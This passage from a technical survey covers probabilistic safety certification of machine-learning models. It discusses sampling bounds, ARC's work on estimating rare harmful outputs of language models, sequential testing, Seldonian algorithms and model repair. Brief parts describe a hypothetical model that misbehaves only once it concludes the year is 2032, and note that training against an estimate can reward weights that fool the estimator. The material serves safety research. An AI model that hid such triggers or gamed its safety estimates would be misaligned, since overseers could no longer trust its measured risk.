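Dropout networks, which switch off random units during each computation, are another example. Berrada and colleagues tested whether such networks still recognize unfamiliar images as unfamiliar after small changes to the pixels. Their measure was the probability that the network is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. For the largest network, they proved that this probability is at least 29%, while simpler bounds gave no guarantee. Random guessing would give 50%, so the guarantee isn't useful yet.

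### Which distribution the certificate is about

All the certificates for Bayesian networks above use a fitted distribution in place of the exact posterior. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI in physics, notes that the exact posterior is usually infeasible to compute for modern networks. The approximation can change the result considerably. If the exact posterior in the one-weight example had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.2, $P_{\text{safe}}$ would be 0.952 instead of 0.994.

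The error can also raise the certified bound. An approximation that is too narrow understates the uncertainty about the weights, and narrow distributions are the easiest to certify. A high bound for a network whose weights have standard deviations of $10^{-5}$ shows little more than that one particular network is safe.

One reply is that people use the approximation itself. If a system draws its weights from the fitted Gaussian, or averages over it, the certificate describes that system exactly. The objection matters only if we read $P_{\text{safe}}$ as the probability, given the data, that the correct network is safe. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of the reason for using a Bayesian network.

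If a better approximation becomes available, only the probabilities of the safe boxes need recalculating, as with boxes of inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the box $[0.5, 1.5]$ still gives a bound of 0.904. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an alternative sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Its output is a finite list of weight vectors, so each vector can be its own box of width zero. This removes the problem of scale, but the certificate applies only to the list, which may represent the posterior poorly.

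Exact calculation is possible in special cases. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) restricts the inner weights to a finite set of candidate settings. The distribution of predictions is then a mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate, with a known formula. This removes the approximation error, but the result still depends on the candidates and the rest of the prior. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is, and tighter bounds do not correct this.

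## Estimating rare failures by sampling and from the weights

Nobody can yet prove useful bounds for a language model with billions of weights, but we can run the model many times and count its failures. Suppose 299 independent trials produce no failures. If the model's satisfaction probability were below 0.99, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. We can therefore conclude, at confidence level 0.95, that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.99.

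To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, we need about $3/\varepsilon$ trials without a failure. A limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. These counts come from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures, which requires fixing the number of trials in advance. For a limit of one in a hundred, allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 299 to 473.

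For a widely used model, a failure rate of one in a million messages may be too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, such a failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low probability estimation as the problem of efficiently estimating

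$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

when this probability is too small for plain sampling. $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a formally specified distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a test that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour in question. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

The test event is artificial, which makes its true probability measurable. The model reads 21 to 34 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score, called a logit. The event is that one chosen target token gets the highest logit. The experiments used three small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, Python fragments that end in a colon, and English words in random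 order. Each distribution draws its tokens independently.

For nearly every combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would usually never produce the target token.

### Importance sampling

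Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $q$ that makes the event common, and corrects for the change with a weight:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

Suppose the input is six random digits and the model fails only on 000000, which has probability one in a million. Let $q$ draw each digit as 0 with probability 0.7 and as any other digit with probability 1/30. The failure then appears in about 118 of 1,000 draws, and each occurrence counts with weight $(0.1/0.7)^6 \approx 0.0000085$. The estimate from 1,000 draws has a typical error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 130 million draws for the same precision.

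If the model also fails on 111111, the true probability doubles, but $q$ produces this input only once in 729 million draws, so the estimate will almost always stay near one in a million, about half the true value. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over all possible repetitions, because a draw of 111111 would count with a weight of 729.

Wu and Hilton construct $q$ in two ways. The first keeps the tokens independent. It uses gradients to measure how much each token $x_i$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit on average, and calls this score $s_i(x_i)$. The new token probabilities are proportional to

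$$p_i(x_i)\,\exp\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big),$$

where a smaller $T$ makes the change stronger. The scores depend on the other tokens, so the method alternates between drawing a batch of inputs and updating the scores.

The second way can also capture combinations of tokens. Here $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\exp(M_t(x)/T)$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit for the whole input. Sampling directly from $q$ isn't possible, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. Each step uses gradients again to propose a new token for one position, then accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which ensures that in the long run the walk visits each input $x$ with frequency $q(x)$.

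### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as 256 random bits gives that hash a probability of $2^{-256}$.

Activation extrapolation needs no such input. It records the network's internal values, or activations, on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. A better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

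1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the logits.
2. Change the coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction.
3. Find the shortest step from the average activation that makes the target token win, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations in which the target wins.

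Running the model 65,536 times gives 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$, and sorting the values of $a$ avoids checking each one. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and contribute equally, detecting an event with probability $10^{-8}$ takes roughly 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the event depends on $a$ alone, the combinations provide no more information than the original runs.

Step 2 makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Wu and Hilton also tried QLD with a much larger budget, and it levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

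### Which method did best

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of the true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, while one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses over the eight input distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
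| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, but its errors were still large. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate eleven times too high or nearly four times too low. The losses are averages, and they varied widely between inputs. In the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that pair letters with words but 2.19 on Spanish text. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods, which nobody on the project had implemented, might have done better still.

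Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, because an estimate of zero has infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the curve, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate.

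Parulekar and Liu also propose their own method, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million probability can be split into six successive levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1. At every level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others, and moves the copies at random within the level. It showed less bias than QLD and did better on two of the three models when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily.

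For a safety requirement, an overestimate is usually less harmful than an underestimate, which favours QLD. But QLD's overestimates come from a wrong assumption, so it might underestimate on another model.

### Larger language models

A deployed language model usually draws its answers at random, so a failure can be rare even for a fixed question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often such failures occur. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight them. On five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, this method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

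Each model received 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. For 74% of the requests, at least one of 10,000 randomly sampled answers was harmful. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these.

The wording of a request can matter even more. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of about one in a million for one request to the model Phi-4, but 0.19 for one of its 25 paraphrases. For another request, they estimated $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far too low for their 10,000 plain samples to confirm. That estimate may be so low only because the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give, as with 111111 above. The estimates also depend on a second language model, which makes mistakes in judging which answers are harmful.

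Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, does not require altering the model. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses it at intervals to shift computation toward the answers that seem more likely to turn harmful. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look as if they may turn harmful. The method puts those two in a suspicious group with total weight 0.02 and the other 98 in a harmless group with total weight 0.98. It then draws 50 answers from each group to continue, which makes many copies of the suspicious answers and drops about half of the harmless ones.

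Each group keeps its total weight, so each suspicious answer now has weight $0.02/50 = 0.0004$. If five suspicious answers end up harmful and no others do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. With plain sampling of 100 answers, the estimate could only have been a multiple of 0.01.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it inefficient. Liu and colleagues got the best results by grouping early text by the model's activations and later text by a harmfulness score. For a small story-writing model that produced toxic text with probability $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, this method was as accurate as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. Using the harmfulness score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, and random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

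For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they report tests only on failures with probabilities of roughly $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$, which plain sampling can estimate. In one category of requests, 2.3% of the method's answers were harmful, compared with 3.8% under plain sampling, so the method had moved effort away from the failures. The method has an advantage if the definition of harm later broadens, because all its samples come from the original model and can be reused, while an altered model may never produce the newly included answers.

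None of these experiments covers long tasks in which a model reasons, uses tools and reacts to a user. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to reasoning models and conversations, but leave testing this to future work. Their method also requires access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

### Calculating the average output without running the network

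In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights alone. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks like those in the earlier proofs. Each network is untrained, with $n$ units in every layer and random weights with variance $2/n$. The inputs are independent standard normal variables.

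The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations' distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
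2. At each weight matrix $W$, transform the cumulants. The means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$, and cumulants of order $k$ need $k$ copies of $W$.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by the first terms of a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit normal variables. A formula then gives the new cumulants up to a chosen order $K$, and the method drops the rest.
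4. At the output, report the mean.

A tiny network, $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2))$, shows where the errors come from. Each inner ReLU has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat the difference as normal, the average output is 0.329. This is higher than the true value of 0.282 because the difference is not normal (it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time). Including its fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each unit sums hundreds of terms, which makes its input much closer to normal.

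The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit does not, so cutting off the series is harmless for the covariances but not for the variances. Wu and colleagues use a separate correction for cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width.

At a fixed depth, the best version of the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. The experiments used ReLU and compared the methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they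 did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current program often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized it for the hardware.

The advantage grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. When that probability is below $1/N$, plain sampling with $N$ samples has a larger typical error than guessing zero. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about two in a million. It remained more accurate than every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$.

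The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a network can also be trained on it by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the calculated error instead of sampled errors. This worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suspect this is because the method is only assured to be accurate for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

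### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to extend such calculations to every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states this hope as the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting $\theta$ of the weights a short explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

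The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled outputs, and $G$ is allowed only about as much time as that many runs of the network would take. The network has a random input $x$ and a second input $c$, which selects the question. Without $c$, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

$G$ must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, its estimate may not rely on unexamined inputs behaving like examined ones. Suppose the initial estimate is 0, and $G$ then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets the output 1 every time. Its new estimate must be $100/2^n$, while sampling would give 1.

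The main argument for the principle is that large deviations have causes. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a difference this large can't be chance, so some structure must produce it, and the explanation can describe that structure. If the explanation is that only ten of the bits matter, $G$ can evaluate all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

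The principle guarantees only that a method can match sampling, which would not help with rare failures. But ARC expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. If we know about this structure, about three million samples are enough to estimate the total probability of $10^{-18}$, whereas plain sampling would need around $10^{18}$ samples.

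An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as training does.

The methods ARC has reported so far are mostly for random objects, including networks, logical formulas and matrices. It has made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer and trained output weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because training can make high-order cumulants the important ones. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC doesn't have yet.

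### What such an estimate can support

An estimate from the weights is neither a sound bound nor a confidence interval. The theorem about cumulant propagation bounds the average squared error over random networks, up to an unspecified constant, and doesn't apply to trained networks. QLD depends on an independence assumption that appears to be wrong. So an estimate of $10^{-9}$ by either method can't establish that a failure probability is below $10^{-6}$.

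Unbiased sampling methods can show that the failure probability $p$ exceeds a limit, but a low estimate doesn't similarly show that $p$ is below the limit. Their estimates are never negative and equal $p$ on average, so by Markov's inequality an estimate exceeds $20p$ at most 5% of the time. An estimate of $10^{-4}$ therefore shows, with confidence 0.95, that $p$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above a limit of one in a million.

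Liu and colleagues also prove that weighted ensemble estimates are approximately normal when there are many samples, which would give an approximate confidence interval. In their toxic-story experiment, however, the estimates varied between runs by more than their average, so the normal approximation was still poor.

ARC argues for relying on estimates from the weights when testers can't trigger a failure. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to write fake news articles from 2032 that convince the model. With a good estimator, they would need only a distribution of articles with random names and events that has a tiny chance of producing a convincing one. The estimator might detect that the harmful behaviour starts when three particular units are active together,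 even if nobody knows an input that activates all three.

We could then train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which adds the failures found in a search to the training data. Training to lower an estimate computed from the weights could also reduce failures that no search has found.

At Hilton's talk, a listener asked why the failure probability under a chosen distribution should be informative about inputs an adversary picks. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, but was unsure whether this was a good answer. The choice of distribution does seem to be a serious problem, because if the distribution gives the trigger zero probability, even a good estimator will return an estimate of zero.

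*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by an ARC researcher, raises other objections. It says that an estimator built on unproved assumptions could perform terribly, though ARC's answer is that some better explanation would then account for the failure. It also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and used. Finally, it warns that someone could in principle scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal how it works, which is one reason ARC wants to monitor training from the start.

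The principle doesn't require $G$ to verify the explanation it receives. ARC considers this acceptable because the estimates would still be accurate on average over training runs. That is too weak for a requirement on one particular model, because the estimate for that model may be inaccurate. Training the model to lower the estimate makes this more likely, because it rewards weights that make the estimate too low as well as weights that make failures rarer.

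## From verdict to decision: accept, check further or repair

In their work on MDPs, Ghosh and colleagues turn the result of a check into a decision as follows:

1. Learn a model from the data and ignore the requirement.
2. Check the model. If it meets the requirement, output it.
3. If it doesn't, look for a small change to the transition probabilities (model repair) or to the reward function (reward repair) that makes it pass. If there is one, output the repaired model.
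4. If there is none, make small changes to the data, retrain and check again. If the new model passes, output it.
5. Otherwise, report that none of these repairs can make the learned model meet the requirement.

SRI International's patent on the same idea, *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, describes a loop that repairs and retrains the model until it passes. If no repair can work, the system notifies the user, who may change the requirement.

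Both versions need a check that answers yes or no. Model checking does this for a Markov chain with known numbers, but many other methods return an interval or an estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and four models get these results:

| Result | Verdict | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.992 to 0.997 | satisfied | accept |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | violated | find the fault, then repair |
| 0.985 to 0.993 | inconclusive | tighten the bounds or collect more data |
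| 0.991, without bounds | none yet | compute bounds |

Only the second result shows that a model fails. Someone who reduced the third interval to its midpoint, 0.989, would start repairing a model that may be fine. If the third interval is wide because some boxes of inputs are undecided, more splitting will narrow it. If it is wide because there were few trials, only more trials will help.

The fourth result could come from a good or a bad model. If 0.991 is the success rate in 1,000 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.983 to 0.996, which contains the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. The same rate in 100,000 runs gives an interval of about 0.990 to 0.992, whose lower end is just above the threshold.

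If the satisfaction probability is extremely close to 0.99, the result may remain inconclusive indefinitely. It helps to set a limit on time or data in advance, and not to accept the model if the result is still inconclusive when that limit is reached.

### Two errors and a region of indifference

A decision based on random runs can lead us to accept a bad model and put an unsafe system into use. It can also lead us to repair a good model, which wastes effort and can do harm, because a change that improves one property may break another.

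Acceptance sampling is a statistical method that limits the rates of both errors. The user chooses $\alpha$, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a good model, and $\beta$, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a bad one. Younes and Simmons (2002) introduced the method to model checking in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*.

These limits can't apply to every model. The probability of acceptance changes smoothly with the satisfaction probability $p$, so it can't be at least 95% at $p = 0.99$ and at most 5% just below that. Younes and Simmons therefore put an indifference region of half-width $w$ around the threshold $t$. A model counts as good if $p \ge t + w$ and as bad if $p \le t - w$, and either verdict is acceptable in between.

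They use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each run whether to stop. After $m$ runs with $k$ failures, it compares how probable the results are for a model at each edge of the region:

$$R = \frac{(t-w)^{m-k}\,(1-t+w)^{k}}{(t+w)^{m-k}\,(1-t-w)^{k}}.$$

A large $R$ is evidence that the model is bad. We reject the model if $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, accept it if $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise do another run. (The error limits hold up to a slight approximation.)

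With $t = 0.99$, $w = 0.005$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, every success multiplies $R$ by about 0.990 and every failure multiplies it by 3. We accept when $R$ falls to 1/19 and reject when it reaches 19. We therefore accept after 292 successes without a failure, and each failure means about 109 more successes are required. We reject if three failures occur within the first 37 runs. The test takes roughly 500 to 600 runs on average if $p$ is at either edge of the region, and about 800 if it is exactly 0.99. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs a little over 1,000.

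PRISM includes this test and lets users set the half-width and the error rates. A "satisfied" result is easy to overinterpret because, in the example, the 5% limit on false acceptances applies only to models with $p \le 0.985$. A model with $p = 0.988$ may pass much more often. For a safety requirement, it seems better to move the whole region above the threshold, for example to 0.99–0.995, so that a model below 0.99 passes at most 5% of the time. The test then needs 585 runs instead of 292 to accept a model if every run succeeds, and about three times as many runs on average for a model with $p = 0.995$.

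The error rates also don't determine what share of the accepted models is bad. Suppose we test 1,000 models, 980 bad and 20 good. With both error rates at 5%, up to 49 bad models pass, along with about 19 good ones. Younes and Simmons at one point write their guarantee as a limit on the probability that an accepted property is false, but we can't get that limit from the test without knowing how common bad models are.

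As a result, when several requirements must all hold, they divide $\beta$ among the individual tests. If $\beta$ is the probability of accepting a bad model, they do not need to divide it, because a model that violates one requirement can pass only if the test for that requirement wrongly accepts it. But a good model fails if any test wrongly rejects it, so $\alpha$ is the rate to divide.

### Checking again after a repair

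The patent's loop is harmless if each check is an exact calculation, because every verdict is then correct for the model checked. But if the verdict depends on test data, repeating the check until the model passes can make the guarantee worthless.

Suppose a controller fails in 2% of situations, and the failures are spread over thousands of different situations. A test on 299 random situations finds about six failures. An engineer adds a special rule for each one and repeats the test on the same 299 situations. The test now finds no failures, so the formula for zero failures gives a satisfaction probability of at least 0.99 with confidence 0.95. The true probability is still about 0.98. This false acceptance was almost certain because the repair used the same data as the check.

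New test data for each round would reveal the remaining failures, but the error probabilities still add up. If ten successive repairs all produce bad models, and each has a 5% chance of passing a new test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the error budget among the rounds as well fixes this. With a total of 0.05 for up to ten rounds, each round gets 0.005, and a test without failures then takes 528 runs instead of 299. If the number of rounds is unknown, each round can get a smaller share than the one before, as with the repeated intervals for the robot arm.

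Confidence sequences, the always-valid intervals that Kueffner and colleagues use, don't solve this problem because each is valid only for a model that doesn't change. A repaired model needs its own sequence and its own share of the error budget.

A bound that covers all candidates at once avoids the need for new data. An interval MDP gives such a bound for policies, so we can repair the policy and recheck it against the same intervals as often as we like. We can't reuse the intervals if the repair changes the system itself, such as its brakes, because the old data no longer describe it. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) includes an algorithm that offers the same choice between using a bound that is valid for everything searched and freezing the chosen candidate before collecting independent data to certify it.

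Another response to a failed check is to lower the standard of evidence. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) examines this for a method that selects safe training data for a policy. When no selection passed the test, one alternative was to rerun the same test with an allowed error probability of 0.5. Across nine tasks, this made one unsafe result safe and one safe result unsafe, and it raised the average safety cost on five. *Certified Safety Curation* objects that the procedure then looks like a test but no longer protects anyone.

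Lowering the target is more honest. If the lower bound on $p$ is 0.985 at confidence 0.95, we cannot claim that $p$ is at least 0.99, but we can still claim that it is at least 0.985 at the original confidence. Users can then decide whether 0.985 is enough.

### A held-out safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a different rule, under which the training procedure returns a model only if there is enough evidence that it is safe. They call such procedures Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement has the form given earlier for random training data: the procedure may return an unsafe model, one with $g > 0$, with probability at most $\delta$. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$. Their algorithms have four steps:

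1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to select one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on $g$ for this candidate, valid with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Step 2 can try thousands of models because it does not use the second part of the data. The test in step 3 happens only once. If the answer is "no solution found" and the user reruns the procedure with another random split, the problem of repeated checks returns.

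The rule treats "violated" and "inconclusive" alike, since the user gets no model in either case. It limits how often a bad model is accepted, but not how often a good model is rejected for lack of data. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page by the same researchers, gives two reasons why a procedure must be allowed to return no model. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting definitions of fairness, or for very high confidence with very little data.

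Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points on a four-point scale. The user required the gap to be at most 0.05 with probability 0.95. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm met this requirement and never returned "no solution found". Both use a normal approximation for the distribution of averages, so the 95% is only approximate.

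Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. A new dosing policy had to avoid increasing low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased it, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier et al., 2022) extends the approach to the long-term effects of decisions such as lending, because a model that looks fair at first can still increase inequality over time. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas et al., 2023) provides software for engineers. *SNPL* (2025) covers several safety outcomes at once and returns to the existing policy if the lower bound for any of them falls below zero.

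Chittepu and colleagues applied the safety test to language models. During training, they require the candidate's estimated average harm to stay below the limit by an extra margin. Without the margin, a candidate tuned on the training data tends to look safer than it is and then fail the test. In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate data set.

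Thirty independent trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1. These trials used resampled versions of the same data, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts after deployment as those in the training data. Harmful requests that were rare in the data may become common, or users may reword them to avoid detection.

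*SMC-ES* (2026) combines the search for a control policy with statistical model checking. It guarantees, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, that the policy violates its safety constraints or earns less than a declared minimum reward in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenarios. This limits how often the policy fails, whereas Chittepu and colleagues limit the average harm.

*Conformal Policy Control* points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the models it returns and can't regulate one that somebody else trained. This is true of the whole algorithm, but the safety test alone works for any frozen model that hasn't seen the test data. If the model fails, the tester has no other candidate to offer.

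### What a failed check may mean

A failed check doesn't always mean the model needs repair. The requirement may forbid something harmless, the threshold may be out of reach, the assumed inputs may be wrong, or the fitted model may misrepresent the real system. Examining the runs that caused the failure helps to tell these cases apart.

A counterexample to a probabilistic requirement is a set of bad runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. A single bad run doesn't prove a violation, because the requirement allows some bad runs. If at most 1% of drives may end in a collision, three kinds of collision with probabilities 0.006, 0.003 and 0.002 form a counterexample, because their total is 0.011 and all three are needed to exceed the limit.

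Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, use counterexamples to find faults in the fitted model. They learn a Markov chain from a system's logs, with each state of the chain grouping many situations in the real system. If the chain violates the requirement, they run the real system and apply the sequential test above to decide whether the runs in the counterexample are as probable there as in the chain. If so, they report a violation; otherwise the counterexample is spurious and the chain needs correcting.

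A spurious counterexample can arise when one state covers situations that behave differently. Suppose the fitted chain has a state "close to the car in front", reached with probability 0.1, and a collision follows with probability 0.2. The collision probability is then 0.02, twice the limit. But the state combines being close at low speed, where 5% of cases end in a collision, with being close at high speed, where 35% do. The logs contain equal numbers of both, so the average is 0.2. If the drives that the requirement covers get close only at low speed, the true probability is $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. The violation then exists only in the fitted chain, and the controller meets the requirement without repair.

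Wang and colleagues find such states by comparing each transition's probability in the chain with its frequency in the logs, which now include the additional runs. They pick the transition whose probability most exceeds its frequency, train a classifier to separate the situations that can lead to the next state from those that can't, and split the state accordingly. Then they learn a new chain and check again.

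The method checks a verdict against the real system only when the fitted chain fails the requirement. If the chain passes, the method outputs it along with the verdict, which is conditional on the chain being correct. A chain that understates a danger can therefore pass unnoticed. If the requirement has a deadline, one can also check a pass by sampling the real system directly.

If the real system reproduces the bad runs, the next step is to decide whether they are actually unacceptable. The SRI patent gives the example of a car that must never exceed the speed limit. If nearly all the violations are brief and occur while the car passes a slow vehicle, and the operator considers this acceptable, the requirement needs an exception. Counterexamples don't reveal the opposite mistake, a requirement that is too weak, because the model then passes.

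For a network with random inputs, the boxes of unsafe inputs are the counterexample. If most of their probability comes from combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur in use, the assumed distribution is wrong, and one can correct it and recalculate the probabilities of the boxes. The correction should be based on evidence about the inputs, not on the wish for a better result.

The threshold is the easiest of these to change. In a case study by Ghosh and colleagues, the same message network passed with a limit of 100 expected forwarding attempts, needed model repair at 40, and had no feasible model repair at 19. If even the best policy for an MDP misses the threshold, the choice is between changing the system and lowering the threshold. The SRI patent suggests deriving thresholds from regulations, such as aviation's limits on failures per hour, or from a cost-benefit analysis. Such a threshold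 is harder to lower just because a model has missed it.

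## Repairing a Markov model, its data or its reward

With $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$, the robot arm from the earlier sections puts its part in place with probability 0.667, below the required 0.75. Raising $x$, the probability of a successful pick, to 0.857 would fix this, as would lowering $y$, the probability of dropping the part, to 0.25. Many combinations of smaller changes to both numbers would also work. Model repair searches for the smallest change that meets the requirement.

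### Model repair as an optimization problem

Bartocci and colleagues start from a Markov chain with transition matrix $P$ that violates its requirement. The user writes down a correction matrix $Z$, whose entries are linear expressions in some unknowns $v_1, \dots, v_r$. The repaired chain has the matrix $P' = P + Z$, under these conditions:

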